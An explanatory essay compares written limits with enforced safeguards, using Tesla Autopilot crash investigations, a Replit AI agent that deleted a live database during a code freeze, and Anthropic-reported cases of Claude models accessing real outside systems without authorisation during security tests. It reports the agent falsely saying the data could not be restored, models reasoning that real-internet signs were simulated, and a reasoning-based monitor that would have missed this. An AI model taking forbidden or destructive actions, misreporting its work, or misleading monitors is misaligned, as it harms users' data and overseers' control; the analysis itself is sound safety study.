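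The contrast applies only to the type of road. Tesla's cars enforced other limits. Autosteer would not start under certain conditions, and the cars checked that the driver's hands were on the wheel.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Autopilot after Teslas using it had hit emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 106 crashes that investigators could assess. In about a quarter of them, the main factor appeared to be the driver's use of the system where the manual warned of limitations, for example off limited-access highways or in rain, snow or ice. These figures do not show how often the manual failed, because NHTSA counted crashes and not the drivers who read the manual and kept the system off in those conditions.

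A lock based on road type would not have prevented the crashes that started the investigation, because all 16 collisions at emergency scenes and roadworks happened on controlled-access highways. In the 11 for which NHTSA had detailed data, the cars had recorded hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the cars had given no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before impact. The check worked as Tesla had designed it, but the danger came from inattention and the check measured hand position, so in the model's terms its detection rate for inattention was low.

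When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. About half had too little data or turned out to be irrelevant, for instance because the other driver was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

- **Frontal collisions (211):** the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
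- **Low traction (145):** the car left the road in conditions such as rain, outside Tesla's recommendations.
- **Accidental override (111):** the driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road.

Thirteen of the frontal collisions were fatal and killed 14 people. In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators estimated how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the collisions: at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds in 19. They concluded that Autopilot's warnings had not kept drivers' attention on the road. They also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors mostly use words such as "assist". Drivers know the product's name but few read the manual, so a name that overstates what the system can do can easily outweigh a careful limitation statement.

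This is strong evidence that Tesla's combination of warnings and weak checks left a serious risk, but not that Super Cruise is safer. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate for Autopilot, because Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. GM (2026) reports that its customers have driven a billion miles hands-free, but a crash rate can't be calculated from mileage alone. Super Cruise also requires drivers to keep their eyes on the road, so any difference in safety might have little to do with the map.

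The map also has a drawback, because a driver on a straight, empty highway that GM has not mapped gets no help, which is the equivalent of a blocked legitimate request. GM has reduced this problem by expanding the network, which covered just over 200,000 miles for its 2021 and 2022 models. Most of the drivers still affected are in the areas that GM maps last.

### The recall and the Benavides verdict

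In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autosteer. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but acknowledged that the feature's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to the feature. The update strengthened the warnings and safeguards but did not block Autosteer by type of road, so the design stayed much the same.

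NHTSA soon began investigating whether the update was enough. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that had the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. A check that the user can switch off is closer to a warning, because it works only for people who choose to leave it on. About 98.8% of the cars had received the update by January 2026, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so distribution was not the problem.

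A jury in Miami considered an earlier crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. As he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

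On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal (2026). The award against Tesla was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)).

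Controlled-access highways have no ordinary intersections, and this road had one, so a limit like GM's would probably have prevented Autosteer from running there. McGee might still have reached for his phone, but a driver who is steering has a strong reason to look up quickly.

Tesla has appealed, with support from business groups. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, argues that the jury held the driver mainly responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. This argument concerns the $200 million award more than the safety of the design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to making carmakers adopt features that are not standard in the industry. This objection is central because the third Restatement's rule depends on what counts as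 a reasonable alternative design. If courts required a safety feature only once it became standard, companies could all avoid liability by leaving it out. But if courts required every feature that any competitor offers, a company could hardly know in advance what the law demanded.

Tesla discontinued Autopilot in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026), and increasingly advertises its more advanced system as "Full Self Driving (Supervised)". "Supervised" states a limitation and is hard for drivers to miss, but it contradicts "Full Self Driving". In March, NHTSA moved its investigation of that system to a stage that can lead to a recall. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and concerns poor visibility and how well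 the system's warnings work in real conditions.

### An AI agent and a live database

An AI agent can violate a written instruction even when the instruction is in its input. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which meant that the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

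According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Nothing in the software stopped the agent from acting against them, although repeating an instruction can help if the reader missed it the first time. The live app and the development work also shared one database, which Lemkin had not expected, so an agent allowed to experiment on test data could also delete customers' data.

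When Lemkin questioned it, the agent answered that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on recovery. Better documents could have prevented the false answer about recovery, though they probably would not have prevented the deletion.

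Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would separate development databases from production (live) ones. Replit's current manual says that, to keep data safe, the agent "is not able to modify the production database". For most apps, the agent can still read live data, but only through a read-only copy. This is the first step in the engineers' order, because Replit removed the agent's ability to do the damage instead of telling it to be careful.

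The restriction slows some legitimate work. An owner who wants to correct a customer's address in the live database has to turn on editing and do it by hand, although the agent could have done it in seconds.

Keeping the development and live databases separate does not fully protect the live data. If the agent deletes a column from the development database, Replit applies the same change to the live database when the owner next publishes the app. The software flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so keeping the data depends on whether the owner reads the warning. For example, an owner who renames a column and does not confirm the new name will lose the data in it. Replit cannot easily block these changes, because some deletions are intentional and only the owner knows which.

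The new design does not enforce a code freeze either. SaaStr points out that a planning-only mode, which lets the owner talk to the agent without changing anything, is useful but does not stop the agent from editing code in other modes. An owner who needs a freeze still has to find a way to revoke the agent's write access.

### A limit that existed only in the prompt

A written limit can do harm if people believe that software enforces it. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

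Anthropic believes, plausibly, that the incidents would not have happened if the testers had isolated the models as intended. The testers could have caught the mistake by running a program before each test that tried to reach an outside address and cancelled the test if it succeeded.

The false description also made the evidence harder to interpret. The models saw signs that they were on the real internet, but often reasoned that these were part of the simulation. Anthropic calls the reasoning biased and the behaviour reckless, rather than an honest misunderstanding. It found that one model, Claude Mythos 5, continued to act harmfully when researchers made the signs clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

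Better instructions might still have helped, since none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to target. When Anthropic replayed parts of another case with added clues that the action was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope would have reduced the risk with at least one model, though isolation would have protected against all of them.

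Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably detect this behaviour. But a check is much weaker when it relies on the account of the system it checks. A different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

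Isolation is impossible when a task needs the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it access. Testers could permit connections only to listed addresses, but they would have to decide in advance which addresses the task required. The institute's test supports Anthropic's argument that a model should behave properly even when other protections fail.

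### What written limits do better

Checks cannot reliably detect some limitations, such as poor judgement. People can at least learn about these from a written statement, though experiments suggest that many will not change their behaviour.

Written limits also let users decide whether a limitation matters for their own use. If the form company blocked all handwriting, it would protect the bank but turn away the archive that needs only rough copies of old letters and accepts the errors. This argument is weaker when someone else bears the risk. McGee could decide to trust Autosteer with his own safety, but his decision also endangered the two people beside the parked SUV, who had no say in it.

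Buyers need written limits because they encounter enforced ones only after purchase. If a tool was never tested on children, for example, a hospital that relied on refusal messages would find out only after buying it. Regulators and outside researchers also need a description of what the software should refuse, or they cannot tell a fault from a deliberate restriction.

The checks also need documenting because some act without a visible refusal, like the safeguards that made Claude Fable 5 less effective at certain research requests. A user who doesn't know about such a check may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do, and waste days on it.

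### Using both

In the model, adding a warning to the check prevented only one more misuse, which makes the warning look almost pointless. Its real value is to the 198 people whose legitimate requests the check blocked. The bank's chatbot could show them this message:

> This assistant does not answer tax questions, because we have not tested its answers to them. You can get documents, such as your annual interest statement, by choosing "Documents" below. The tax office or an accountant can advise you about your own tax.

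The message explains the limit and the reason for it, and tells customers on either side of the limit what they can do next. Unlike a sign-up notice, it also reaches people when it applies to them.

Suppose that half of the 198 customers find what they need through the "Documents" button, and that 20 of the 95 people who wanted tax advice use it to return to the chatbot and get an answer on a second try. The check now prevents 75 misuses and blocks 99 legitimate requests. Compared with the warning alone, the break-even ratio falls from 2.7 to 99/(75 − 21), or about 1.8. The button therefore makes the check easier to justify, even though it lets some misuse through. In a system that controls medicine doses, however, 20 extra misuses could be far too many, and a pharmacist should decide on each exception.

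The bank also has to keep the notice and the classifier consistent. If an update breaks the classifier, the notice will describe a protection that no longer exists, as the prompts in Anthropic's tests did. After every update, the bank could test the chatbot with a few questions it should refuse and a few it should answer, which would show whether the classifier blocks too little or too much.
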